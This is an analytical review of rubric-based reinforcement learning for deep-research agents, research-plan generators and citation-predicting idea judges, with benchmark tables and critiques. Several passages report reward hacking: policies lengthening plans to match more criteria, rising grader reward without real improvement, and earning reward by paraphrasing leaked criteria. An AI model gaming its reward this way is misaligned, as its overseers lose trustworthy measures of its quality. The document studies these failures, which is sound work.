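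In the method that gave the best results in *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one mark from 1 to 10. A 7B model trained on these marks did better than one trained on marks given without a rubric. The relative gain was up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

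A smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 others for testing, helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
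| Rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference answer scored only 0.3 points higher than a judge with the answer and no rubric, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better. Much of a rubric's value evidently comes from the reference answer used to write it. GPT-4o-mini graded answers both in training and on the test, so HealthBench had no held-out judge, though the doctors' criteria were independent of the training rubrics. The GPQA gain doesn't have this weakness, because a multiple-choice answer is right or wrong.

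Leaving the faults out of the rubrics kept the HealthBench score at 37.2%, and dropping the criteria's importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that a language model is bad at predicting which errors another model will make. A model writing a rubric can also copy errors from the question. One chemistry question asks about "immulcifiers", presumably emulsifiers, and its rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining how immulcifiers work.

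### How DR Tulu's rubrics change during training

In November 2025, Shao and colleagues extended rubric training to agents that search. They objected that a rubric written in advance covers only what its writer already knows and can't anticipate what the policy will do. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics, keeps adding criteria during training. The full recipe has five steps:

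1. **Imitation.** Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learns from about 16,000 search sessions, most of them by GPT-5. Roughly 10,000 end in long answers and 6,000 in short ones.
2. **Initial rubrics.** Reinforcement learning uses about 9,000 other questions. For the 5,000 or so that came from real users, software runs a search, and a language model writes criteria from the top ten results. These criteria stay in place throughout training. The other 4,000 come from *Rubrics as Rewards*, along with their rubrics.
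3. **New criteria.** At each training step, the policy makes eight attempts at each of 32 questions. GPT-4.1 compares the eight attempts, including what each search returned, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths or new facts that the existing rubric misses, and negative ones describe faults.
4. **Scoring.** GPT-4.1-mini marks every answer against every criterion, and GRPO updates the policy.
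5. **Pruning.** Software deletes any new criterion on which all eight answers got the same mark. It keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the largest standard deviation.

The third step addresses the problem Gunjal and colleagues had with faults, since GPT-4.1 can describe errors it has just been shown. In a small test without search, Shao and colleagues trained a model on one request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The initial rubric only required the survey to mention the first paper on the subject. Some attempts contained Python code instead of a survey. New negative criteria penalised this, and code became rarer than in a run with a fixed rubric. Such criteria can also penalise an agent for copying sources word for word to gain citation reward.

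Searching makes the criteria more specific. Of the criteria that a model wrote from memory, 22% stated a definite fact the answer should contain, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of the evolving ones. A judge can easily check whether a report mentions two named benchmarks, but if the criterion only asks for a discussion of benchmarks, a vague or invented discussion may pass.

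Deleting criteria on which every answer gets the same mark is harmless, because they don't affect the advantages. Ranking the rest by standard deviation is riskier. A criterion that four of the eight answers meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single answer meets has 0.33. If only one attempt found a crucial paper, the ranking could drop the criterion that rewards it and keep one about a trivial difference that split the group in half. Standard deviation also doesn't distinguish real differences between answers from inconsistent marking.

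Three auxiliary rewards support the rubric. The format reward gives 0.5 for a marked final answer, 0.3 for at least one citation and 0.2 for at least one search query. The search reward rises by a third with each search, up to three. For citations, a judge rates how fully the cited text supports each claim (recall r) and whether it is relevant (precision p), and the reward is

0.6 × average of 2rp / (r + p) + 0.4 × share of cited sources that exist.

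In its answer on corporate reporting, DR Tulu cited an article for a claim that went slightly beyond the article's snippet. A judge that detected this would give r = 0.5 and p = 1, so the claim would score 0.67 instead of 1. A claim that needs a citation and has none scores 0. If an answer contains one fully supported claim, one partly supported claim and one missing a necessary citation, the average is 0.56, and the reward is 0.73 if all the cited sources exist. The second term is generous, because an answer that cites only real but irrelevant sources still earns 0.4.

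The final run took 4,000 steps over 70 days and used about 27,000 GPU-hours. More GPUs would not have made it faster, because limits on search requests determined its speed.

### Results on four benchmarks

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on HealthBench, DeepResearch Bench, SQAv2 and ResearchQA. Answers to SQAv2 questions must synthesize scientific literature and are also graded on their citations. ResearchQA questions cover 75 academic fields.

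| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu after SFT | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 with search | 74.8 | 59.5 | 78.2 | 50.7 | 65.8 |

These are the published averages, but the four SFT scores average 54.5, so reinforcement learning added about 11 points. Many scores for proprietary systems came from leaderboards or from samples of 100 questions because running the systems is expensive. OpenAI Deep Research's HealthBench and ResearchQA scores come from such samples, and its DeepResearch Bench score comes from the benchmark's creators. Under these conditions, a lead of 0.7 points is too small to show which system is better.

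The tie also depends on one benchmark, SQAv2. OpenAI Deep Research is ahead on the other three by 1 to 3.5 points. On SQAv2, the two systems cover the required content about equally well (92.4 for DR Tulu and 91.5 for OpenAI), but DR Tulu scores higher on citation precision (90.5 compared with 77.4) and citation recall (71.6 compared with 43.1). Part of this gap may come from the citation format. DR Tulu points to a short passage, whereas OpenAI's agent gives only a web address, so the graders had to download the page and use its text as the evidence.

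DR Tulu has a much clearer advantage in price, at about $0.002 per SQAv2 question compared with $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research. Training on long questions also raised its average accuracy on short ones from 58.0% to 61.3%.

GPT-4.1-mini grades ResearchQA and also supplied DR Tulu's training reward, so this benchmark has no held-out judge. But DR Tulu gained 7.2 points on it, less than on SQAv2 and HealthBench, which other models graded. If DR Tulu had mainly learned to suit GPT-4.1-mini's grading, ResearchQA should have shown one of the largest gains.

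### Which parts of the reward helped

In the first 1,000 steps, the SQAv2 score rose by 13.5 points and the other three scores by only 1 to 4. Over the next 3,000 steps, SQAv2 rose by 2.5 points, while HealthBench rose by 10.6 and the other two by more than 5 each.

The citation reward probably explains much of the gain in the first phase. Shao and colleagues argue that the rubrics drove the gains, because an experiment that continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 ended with an average of 61.2 without the citation reward and 60.6 with it. But the citation reward had levelled off by step 650, so the experiment can't show how much the reward contributed before then. The second phase is better evidence for the rubrics, since they switched the citation reward off from step 650 to step 3,350. They then switched it back on because citation quality had begun to fall.

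A separate set of shorter runs compared rubrics that stayed fixed during training. Each run started from an early SFT model that averaged 54.7 across the benchmarks and trained for 500 steps on literature questions. Using one general rubric for every question raised the average to 54.8. Rubrics that a model wrote for each question from memory raised it to 55.6, and search-based rubrics raised it to 56.7. All three runs improved on SQAv2 by 7 to 10 points but got worse on most of the other benchmarks. The run with search-based rubrics had the highest average mainly because its scores on those other benchmarks fell the least.

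Adding evolving criteria improved performance by at most another 2 points, with the gap widening over 2,500 steps. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from starting with specific, well-informed criteria, though new ones might matter more in a longer run.

Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps the average was 58.3, 1.3 points below the run with GPT judges. They conclude that the method doesn't need a stronger model as judge. That is true of citations, where the judge only has to compare a claim with a given passage. The evidence is weaker for the rest of the report, because SQAv2 rose by 13 points with the Qwen judge while the other benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 1.6.

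Training reward and benchmark scores usually rose together within a single run, but reward was a poor guide to which run produced the best model. When reinforcement learning started from Qwen3-8B without SFT, it reached a higher reward than the normal run and much lower benchmark scores. Shao and colleagues suggest that when all the attempts are poor, the judge may choose between them on superficial features.

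### Forty-seven questions about gene variants

Benchmark questions rarely come from someone with a decision to make, so to get closer to real use, Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts on 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants. The answers help determine whether a patient might benefit from antisense therapy, which uses short strands of genetic material to change how cells read a gene. Specialists had already agreed on the key facts for each variant. DR Tulu had no training for this task.

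DR Tulu did much better than untrained Qwen3-8B with the same search tools on all four measures. It gave the experts' facts less often than the systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini, but was competitive with them at providing the right kind of evidence, supporting its claims and connecting its sources. This fits the benchmark results, in which citation is its main strength.

The measure of support is lenient. If only a source's title is available, the judge is instructed to accept the source when the title suggests it is relevant. In a sample report, DR Tulu correctly states that it found no direct laboratory tests of the variant and infers its effect from what is known about the gene. The same report claims that variant catalogues stress the need for such tests, but the page it cites is unlikely to support this, since its title describes it as a list of 90 pathogenic variants.

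### Writing the question and the rubric together

DR Tulu starts with a question and works out what a good answer should contain. In June 2026, *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reversed the order. Its software picks a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and breaks it into smaller and smaller questions, keeping only those it can answer from documents it has found. For coral bleaching, the first branches might be causes, effects on fish and attempts at restoration. The result is an *evidence tree* with three levels below the topic and about 55 questions.

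A language model then works upward from the most specific questions and writes one broad research question that covers them, together with about seven criteria. Some criteria check facts against documents from the tree, and the others check comparison and reasoning. GPT-5.1 reviewed the results, revised more than 90% and discarded 8%, which left 9,064 question–rubric pairs. The criteria stay fixed during training and count for half of the reward. Format, citations and searching make up the rest.

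The resulting agent also started from Qwen3-8B, but its SFT used only 200 example sessions. After 140 steps of reinforcement learning, it averaged 68.3 on SQAv2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench. Zhu and colleagues compare this with a DR Tulu checkpoint from step 1,900, which scored 68.2, and report that their agent used 750 GPU-hours, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu.

Better rubrics account for only part of that saving. DR Tulu's training had to wait for live search services, while Zhu and colleagues trained on a local collection, and the two projects used different GPUs. The number of attempts is a fairer measure, and it gives a saving of 6.8 times. DR Tulu also kept improving after step 1,900, and the finished model averages 69.8 on the same three benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues reached 69.4 when they doubled their data and training steps.

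They also tested the rubrics directly on 750 reports by their agent, pairing each with a version that contained three to five false facts, such as a wrong date or name. A judge using the evidence-tree rubrics scored the original higher in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% when using rubrics that a model wrote from the question and a search. This is an improvement on simulated peer review, in which damage to a paper's soundness could go unnoticed. But the agent had trained on evidence-tree rubrics, so its reports may have been especially likely to contain the facts those rubrics check.

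In another comparison, Zhu and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the rubrics. After 75 steps, the average score was 67.1 with evidence-tree rubrics, 64.8 with rubrics written from memory and 63.3 with search-based ones. Shao and colleagues found the opposite order for the last two, so it remains unclear how much a quick search helps the rubric writer. The comparison also favours evidence-tree rubrics, because each question was written to match a tree. Real users' questions don't come with a tree, and their rubrics still have to come from guesswork or further research.

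### DR Tulu's standing in 2026

Other groups have kept using DR Tulu. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (July 2026) used it as the search agent for testing which documents lead to better reports. Several groups have also claimed to beat DR Tulu.

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) extended DR Tulu's method from final answers to four stages of an attempt: planning, research, review and writing. The judge scores each stage separately, and earlier stages also get some of the credit for later ones. This gives report-writing agents step-level rewards like those that search agents had derived from stored answers. The agent also learns to write notes on finished attempts for use in later ones. It averaged 55.5 on four benchmarks, compared with 53.6 for DR Tulu's 1,900-step checkpoint and 59.9 for OpenAI Deep Research. The four benchmarks include ResearchRubrics instead of SQAv2,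 so DR Tulu's average excludes its best benchmark.

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, had a research agent search in several rounds before writing each rubric. Trained with GPT-5's rubrics for only 1,000 questions, their model scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench. These scores were 3.8 and 3.2 points above the best of the other models they tested, which included DR Tulu. Both are lower than the scores Shao and colleagues published for DR Tulu, but the results aren't comparable because Mei and colleagues used a simulated search tool for all the models. They also let the model write its own rubrics over three rounds of training. The first round improved its reasoning but made its research worse, and later rounds recovered some of the loss.

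DR Tulu has therefore mostly kept its standing among small open agents. Newer methods learn faster and beat its earlier checkpoint, but neither *DEEPRUBRIC* nor *RubricEM* compares its agent with the finished 4,000-step model. All of these agents started from Qwen3-8B, so it is unclear how much the newer rubrics would help a larger model. The claim that DR Tulu matches OpenAI Deep Research has held up less well, because it depends on SQAv2's citation scores and on results for a commercial system from 2025.

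## From December 2025: training models to write research plans

A judge can check a report against the sources it cites, but a research plan describes work that nobody has done. Carrying out every plan during training would be too expensive, so in December 2025 Goel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, took their criteria for grading plans from published papers. A paper's authors have already solved the problem they describe, so a language model can read the paper, reconstruct the problem, and list what a good solution needs.

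### A goal and ten criteria from each paper

Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, reads each paper and describes up to three ideas that it identifies as new. For each idea it writes a research goal, 15 draft criteria and a reference solution, which summarises the paper's approach. The goal should state the constraints without hinting at the answer, and the criteria can't require particular results, because the plan is written before there are any. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, cuts the criteria to ten and scores each set for quality. Only the highest-scoring set from each paper goes into the dataset.

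Goel and colleagues collected 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers at the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences, 6,573 from preprints in eight quantitative fields such as physics and economics, and a third set from medical papers. The machine-learning test goals come from roughly the top 2% of conference papers. The preprint test goals come from August and September 2025, after the release of the models in the study, so those models can't have memorised the papers.

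The table shows how Claude judged a plan by the starting model on six of the ten criteria for the goal of improving tool documentation.

| Criterion | Stated in the goal? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Works without manual intervention | Yes | Satisfied |
| Keeps the documentation current as tools change | Yes | Satisfied |
| Handles many tools without much more computing | Yes | Not satisfied |
| Learns about tools by trial and error | No | Not satisfied |
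| Explores a diverse range of uses | No | Not satisfied |
| Stops revising when consecutive versions agree | No | Not satisfied |

The starting model proposed logging real tool calls, checking them for mismatches with the documentation, and having a language model draft corrections. Five of the ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal, and Claude passed the plan on four of those and none of the others. On the trial-and-error criterion, Claude objected that the system only monitors existing use and never experiments. The objection is accurate, but trial and error is the published paper's method, and logs from enough real users might work just as well.

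### How the frozen grader scores a plan

The starting model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters that uses three billion for each token. The grader is the frozen copy of this model described earlier, and besides the paper's criteria it sees the reference solution. Models of this size tended to be too lenient, so the prompt tells the grader to list the plan's weaknesses first. For each criterion, the grader then checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines:

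1. It meets every part of the criterion.
2. It explains in specific detail how to do the work.
3. It has no important flaw that the plan overlooks.
4. It gives a convincing reason for the chosen approach.
5. It costs no more money or effort than necessary.
6. It raises no ethical problems.
7. It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

A criterion counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation, so a plan gets no credit for merely claiming to do something. In testing, GPT-5 judged the tool documentation plan even more strictly than Claude did, passing only two of the ten criteria. It rejected the claim of full automation because the plan is supposed to need no human annotation but relies on a classifier trained on human-annotated edits.

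The reward is

satisfied criteria / all criteria − penalty,

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers around it, and 0 otherwise. A 700-word plan that satisfies four of ten criteria earns 0.4, while an 800-word plan that satisfies all ten earns 0. Any reasoning the model does before writing the plan doesn't count towards the limit.

Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans grew much longer in early training runs. A longer plan has more chances to satisfy a criterion, and language-model judges also tend to score longer plans higher. Other rubrics create the same incentive. In the collections examined in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), criteria that reward an answer for containing something carry 90.2% of the weight.

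Goel and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO, using eight plans per goal and no KL penalty. For machine learning, they kept the model from step 100 because the training grader's scores soon kept rising without a matching rise in the scores Claude gave.

### What machine-learning experts preferred

For the main test, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare the starting model's plans with the trained model's plans for 100 goals. Three experts assessed each goal, with 45 minutes allotted per assessment, for a total of 225 hours. One annotator in a pilot study had used a language model to do the work, so the instructions for the main study contained hidden text to detect anyone who pasted the instructions into a language model.

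| Question | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The abstract reports that experts preferred the trained model for 70% of goals, but 70.0% is the share of individual assessments that favored it. All three experts preferred the trained model on 31 goals and rejected it on two. If each expert had an independent 70% chance of preferring it on every goal, all three would prefer it on about 34 goals and reject it on about three. The unanimous verdicts therefore add little to the overall figure and give no sign that the experts agreed on which goals had benefited most from training.

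Training raised the average score from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, a small improvement on plans that were already fairly good. On the study's scale, 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes, which a researcher could mostly follow with some further thought.

The two losses are surprising because the reward covers both qualities, with specific, easily understood instructions in the second guideline and efficiency in the fifth. Goel and colleagues suspect that the grader was bad at judging efficiency, since its judgments showed an improvement while those of stronger models showed a decline. The word limit may also have reduced clarity, because a plan that covers more requirements in the same 750 words has less room to explain each one. The experts' comments partly support this, as they described the starting model's plans as simpler but often vague or in breach of explicit constraints.

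After comparing the plans, the experts rated the criteria. They considered 84% at least necessary for a good plan and the other 16% optional, irrelevant or harmful, but the reward weighted all criteria equally.

In the ICML conference version, Goel and colleagues add a comparison with Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger commercial model from 2025. Experts preferred the trained model's plans for 59.6% of goals.

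### Training in one field and testing in another

Experts assessed only machine-learning plans. For other fields, Goel and colleagues averaged scores from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which graded the plans with the same kind of rubric as in training. These models' agreement with the experts was better than chance but far from close. The table gives the average share of criteria satisfied, calculated from the published scores, with the relative gain over the starting model in brackets.

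| Model | Machine-learning goals | Preprint goals | Medical goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.6% | 27.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on machine learning | 31.4% (+23%) | 31.2% (+14%) | 41.2% (+4%) |
| Trained on preprints | – | 30.6% (+12%) | 40.9% (+3%) |
| Trained on medicine | 29.8% (+16%) | 32.1% (+17%) | 45.0% (+14%) |

(The missing entry is a probable error in the paper, which lists identical scores for the preprint-trained model on machine-learning and preprint goals.)

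The paper's abstract puts the gains within a model's own field at 12–22%, but its results section puts them at 10–15%. The unrounded gains are 22.6% for machine learning, 13.6% for medicine and 11.8% for preprints, so the abstract's range is about right and the range in the results section leaves out the largest gain.

Goel and colleagues report that the medical model, which trained only on medical papers, gained 15% on machine-learning goals (the published scores give 16%). On preprint goals, it beat the model trained on preprints. They suggest that preprints may be worse training material because they have not been peer reviewed. The medical model also trained for 140 steps, while the other two trained for 100, which could account for some of its lead.

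Transfer in the other direction was weak. Training on machine learning papers or on preprints improved medical plans by only 3–4%, compared with 14% for training on medical papers. A model can apparently learn general planning habits from medical papers, such as stating controls and justifying choices, but planning a medical study well also seems to require something it doesn't learn from the other papers.

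Outside machine learning, the evidence for these gains depends heavily on which model judges the plans and whether it uses a rubric. When Claude compared whole plans without a rubric, it chose the trained model's plan only 29% of the time for preprint goals and 28.5% for medical goals, even though the scores it gave using a rubric had risen in both fields. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the trained models' plans.

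### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Goel and colleagues tested the parts of the method on a smaller model with four billion parameters (4B), using Claude's rubric scores.

| Plans | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Starting 4B model | 12.0% |
| After SFT on the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, paper's criteria only | 19.8% |
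| Both, with a KL penalty | 23.3% |
| Both, without a KL penalty (final recipe) | 29.7% |
| Reference solutions themselves | 24.1% |

SFT made the model much worse, even though the reference solutions it was trained to imitate scored twice as high as its own. The model picked up their style, down to using the same first word, but began to miss requirements stated in the goal. Its loss on unseen reference solutions still fell from 1.98 to 1.13, so the loss was a misleading measure of progress. The reference solutions lacked many details and much of the reasoning because Llama 4 Maverick left these out when it summarised the papers, so the result doesn't show that SFT on plans by experts would fail.

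The general guidelines and the paper's own criteria each raised the score by 8 or 9 points alone, and by almost 18 together. This score favours the combination, because Claude also counts a criterion as met only if no guideline is violated. To check for this, Goel and colleagues had models compare whole plans without the rubric. These models preferred the combination to the guidelines alone 63% of the time, and to the paper's criteria alone 69% of the time. But on feasibility they preferred it only 16% and 29% of the time, so the loss of simplicity that the experts noticed also appears here.

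Removing the KL penalty added 6.4 points, more than any improvement to the grader. Having the 4B model grade itself gave 21.7%, and the 30B grader gave only 23.3% with twice as many training steps. Without the penalty, only early stopping limits how far the policy drifts, and early stopping requires a better judge than the one supplying the reward. Goel and colleagues point out that developers of the strongest models have no such judge and would need human experts for this step as well.

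### New skills or existing ones

Goel and colleagues write that their training may be eliciting planning abilities the model already had. Several of their results fit this. A hundred training steps were enough, half of the 4B model's gain came from guidelines with no field-specific knowledge, and medical training improved machine-learning plans. Llama 3.1 8B, whose plans were very vague at first, went from 4.9% to 18.5% once it had learned to give details about its choices.

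The way the reward works also suggests this. The grader has access to the published idea, but the policy receives only a number. If none of eight plans for the tool documentation goal includes a rule for when to stop revising, that criterion adds nothing to any of the rewards and can't affect the update. If one plan does include such a rule, GRPO makes similar plans more likely. Training can therefore strengthen only ideas that the policy already produces occasionally. Over many steps, small shifts could still lead to plans that the starting model would almost never have written, so the line between eliciting a skill and teaching one isn't sharp. One could test this directly by sampling many plans from the starting model and checking whether the best ones match the trained model's.

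If the suggestion is right, the method mainly brings a model's typical plan closer to its best one, and better plans will depend on better starting models. The comparison with larger models is consistent with this. On machine-learning goals, the trained model scored 31.4%, close to Grok 4's 30.5% but far below GPT-5's 46.5%. GPT-5 was one of the three judges, but the other two also scored it highest. To teach new skills, Goel and colleagues propose giving the model the grader's written objections as well as the score.

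### PaperGym and criteria that repeat the question

Half of the criteria for the tool documentation goal appear in the goal itself, so a plan can address them by repeating that the system will be automated, scalable and up to date. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this *criterion leakage* in *PaperGym* and attribute it to drawing the question and the criteria from the same part of a paper. A model can then earn reward by paraphrasing the question instead of planning.

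Their software separates the two by sorting each paper's content into four parts: research goal, background, method and experimental design. One model writes the question from the first two parts and a reference answer from the last two. Another model writes ten criteria from the question alone and ten more from the question and answer together. It merges the lists, removes duplicates, ranks the remaining criteria by importance to the reference answer, and keeps the top ten. Nearly two-thirds of the final criteria concern the method, and the rest concern the experiments. The dataset by Goel and colleagues covers experimental design mostly through its general guidelines.

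The resulting dataset, PaperGym-20k, has 20,000 questions from computer science, physics and economics. To measure leakage, Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each question with its criteria and asked it which criteria it could infer directly from the question.

| Dataset | Criteria inferable from the question |
|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k | 3.7% |
| HealthBench | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
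| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| Goel and colleagues, machine learning | 31.3% |
| Goel and colleagues, preprints | 34.1% |

These figures probably overstate the problem for Goel and colleagues. Their grader rejects a plan that only claims to meet a requirement, so merely paraphrasing the goal shouldn't earn much reward. Criteria that repeat the goal are also useful, because a plan that ignores an explicit constraint is bad however original it is. Experts gave the trained model its biggest advantage on meeting such constraints. A criterion that nobody could infer from the question may be peculiar to one paper's solution. Low leakage is desirable only if the criteria are also necessary, and Wang and colleagues, unlike Goel and colleagues, did not have experts check this.

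One of their own experiments also complicates the case against leakage. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned more from criteria written from the question alone, scoring 13.2 on a test of methods and 10.2 on a test of experimental design, than from criteria based on the reference answer, which gave 12.3 and 9.3. It did best when trained on the combined list, with 14.2 and 10.5. The differences are small, but they suggest that criteria a model can think of without seeing the solution are useful for training.

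Wang and colleagues use the criteria in two stages of training. The first, *self-distillation*, uses two copies of the same model. The student writes a plan from the question alone. The teacher reads the plan alongside the criteria and gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student gets guidance on every token instead of one score for the whole plan. The second stage is GRPO, with 70% of the reward from the ten criteria and 30% from the seven guidelines of Goel and colleagues.

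Over five benchmarks, an 8B model averaged 33.7 before training, 35.8 after self-distillation alone, 35.9 after GRPO alone and 38.6 after both. The combined run had more training than either stage alone, but reversing the two stages gave only 37.3. GRPO alone barely helped the 1.7B model, probably because its plans were all so weak that they earned similar rewards. SFT on the reference answers changed the averages by less than a point in either direction, which suggests that the collapse Goel and colleagues saw was partly due to their poor reference solutions. The trained 8B model narrowly beat Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, on ResearchQA, but Kimi averaged 51.6 over all five benchmarks.

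For PaperGym's best-known result, Wang and colleagues trained one copy of the 1.7B model on PaperGym's computer-science questions and another on RubricHub Science, then compared both with the untrained model on the 685 machine-learning test goals from Goel and colleagues. A panel of language models judged the PaperGym model's plan best 58.1% of the time, the RubricHub model's 28.2% and the untrained model's 13.7%.

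This is good evidence that PaperGym's data suit the task better than RubricHub's, but lower leakage is only one possible reason. Another is that PaperGym's training questions are closer in subject to the test goals. The comparison also used only self-distillation, so it didn't test how well the criteria work as a reward. A more informative experiment would compare training on the dataset by Goel and colleagues with training on a version of it without the leaked criteria.

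When Wang and colleagues added GRPO after self-distillation, the plans became more novel but less scientifically sound. The 1.7B model beat its untrained version in 73.6% of comparisons after self-distillation alone, but in 68.2% after both stages, even though its benchmark scores had gone up. Its win rate for novelty rose from 63.2% to 80.0%, while its win rate for scientific soundness fell from 72.0% to 62.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which the model wrote longer and more complicated plans to match more criteria. Their reward has no length penalty. A word limit like the one Goel and colleagues used might help, although the plans from Goel and colleagues' model still became needlessly complex.

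## 2026: training models to propose research ideas

Unlike a model that writes research plans for a given goal, a model that proposes ideas has to decide what is worth studying. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (March 2026, since revised), Tong, Li and colleagues base the reward for that choice on citations. They define an idea's potential impact as the number of citations its paper is expected to receive over time. They first train one model to predict which of two papers received more citations, then use its predictions to reward a second model for proposing ideas.

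### A judge that predicts citations

The judge was trained on 720,341 pairs of preprints, matched by subfield and approximate date. The citation gap in each pair had to be at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs. Given both titles, abstracts and publication dates, the judge writes out its reasoning and then answers A or B. It is trained using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 for choosing the other. This stage therefore has known correct answers, as does the training of search agents on short-answer questions.

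In the tests, the judge sees each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it is right both times. A model that always picks the first paper therefore scores zero. A model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and much of that gain probably came from losing a preference for one position. Larger models may have gained a little in the same way.

The best judge, with 30 billion parameters, reached 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. The difference is 11 of the 1,000 pairs, too few to show which is better. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science, and the trained judge did better on physics and mathematics.

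| Test | 30B model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main citation test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Mathematics, after training on computer science only | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |

The judge kept its accuracy on later papers but gained much less in fields it had not trained on. Most of the test pairs are also fairly easy. In the main test, the more cited paper has at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The review-score pairs come from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. High accuracy on such pairs is weak evidence that the judge can rank papers with similar citation counts or review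 scores.

A judge could also do well by recognising the work of famous groups, even without seeing their names. Tong and colleagues tested for this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, and tested for the effect of topic with another 245 pairs on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so fame and topic can't explain the whole gain.

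### Ideas in a round-robin

For the second stage, the idea generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It makes eight attempts per paper. The judge compares every idea with every other, 28 comparisons in all, and is told to suppose that both papers appeared at the same time. The reward for an idea is

wins / (number of ideas − 1).

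Tong and colleagues chose comparisons because it is easier to say which of two ideas is better than to give one idea a score. In a group of four, for example, the ideas might have 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins.

| Idea | Wins | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| Second | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| Third | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is always 0.5, because each comparison has exactly one winner, and the standard deviation is about 0.37. Four poor ideas therefore earn the same rewards as four excellent ones, and the average doesn't rise as the ideas improve. Progress can only be measured by comparing the model with another model.

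The round-robin avoids the ties that can leave GRPO without a training signal. In a group of four or eight, the ideas can't all win equally often, so GRPO always updates the model, even when the ideas are equally good and the judge's verdicts are mostly noise.

### How much the citation training added

In the main experiment, Tong and colleagues trained a 30B generator with a smaller, 4B version of the judge. To evaluate the generator, they had GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro vote on whether it or its starting model had the better idea for each of 200 papers. They then repeated the experiment with an untrained copy of the 4B judge supplying the reward.

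| Judge used for the reward | Judge's accuracy on citations | Win rate, papers from the training period | Win rate, later papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained on citations | 77.3% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| 4B, untrained | 58.1% | 73.0% | 70.5% |

A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. Training against the untrained judge raised the win rate to 73.0%, a gain of 23 points, compared with 31.5 points for the full method. On later papers, the gains were 20.5 and 33 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against a language-model judge at all, and about a quarter to two-fifths came from teaching that judge about citations. This additional gain is probably real, since it appears in both sets of papers and is larger than chance would usually produce.

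The improvement from training is surprisingly large, given that the judge was only 58.1% accurate on real papers. The untrained judge may be better than that score suggests, because the score also penalises inconsistent answers. But the judge and the three voting models may also share preferences that have little to do with citations, such as for broad claims and catchy names. The voting models even received the same prompt that the judge received during training, which asks which paper has the higher citation count.

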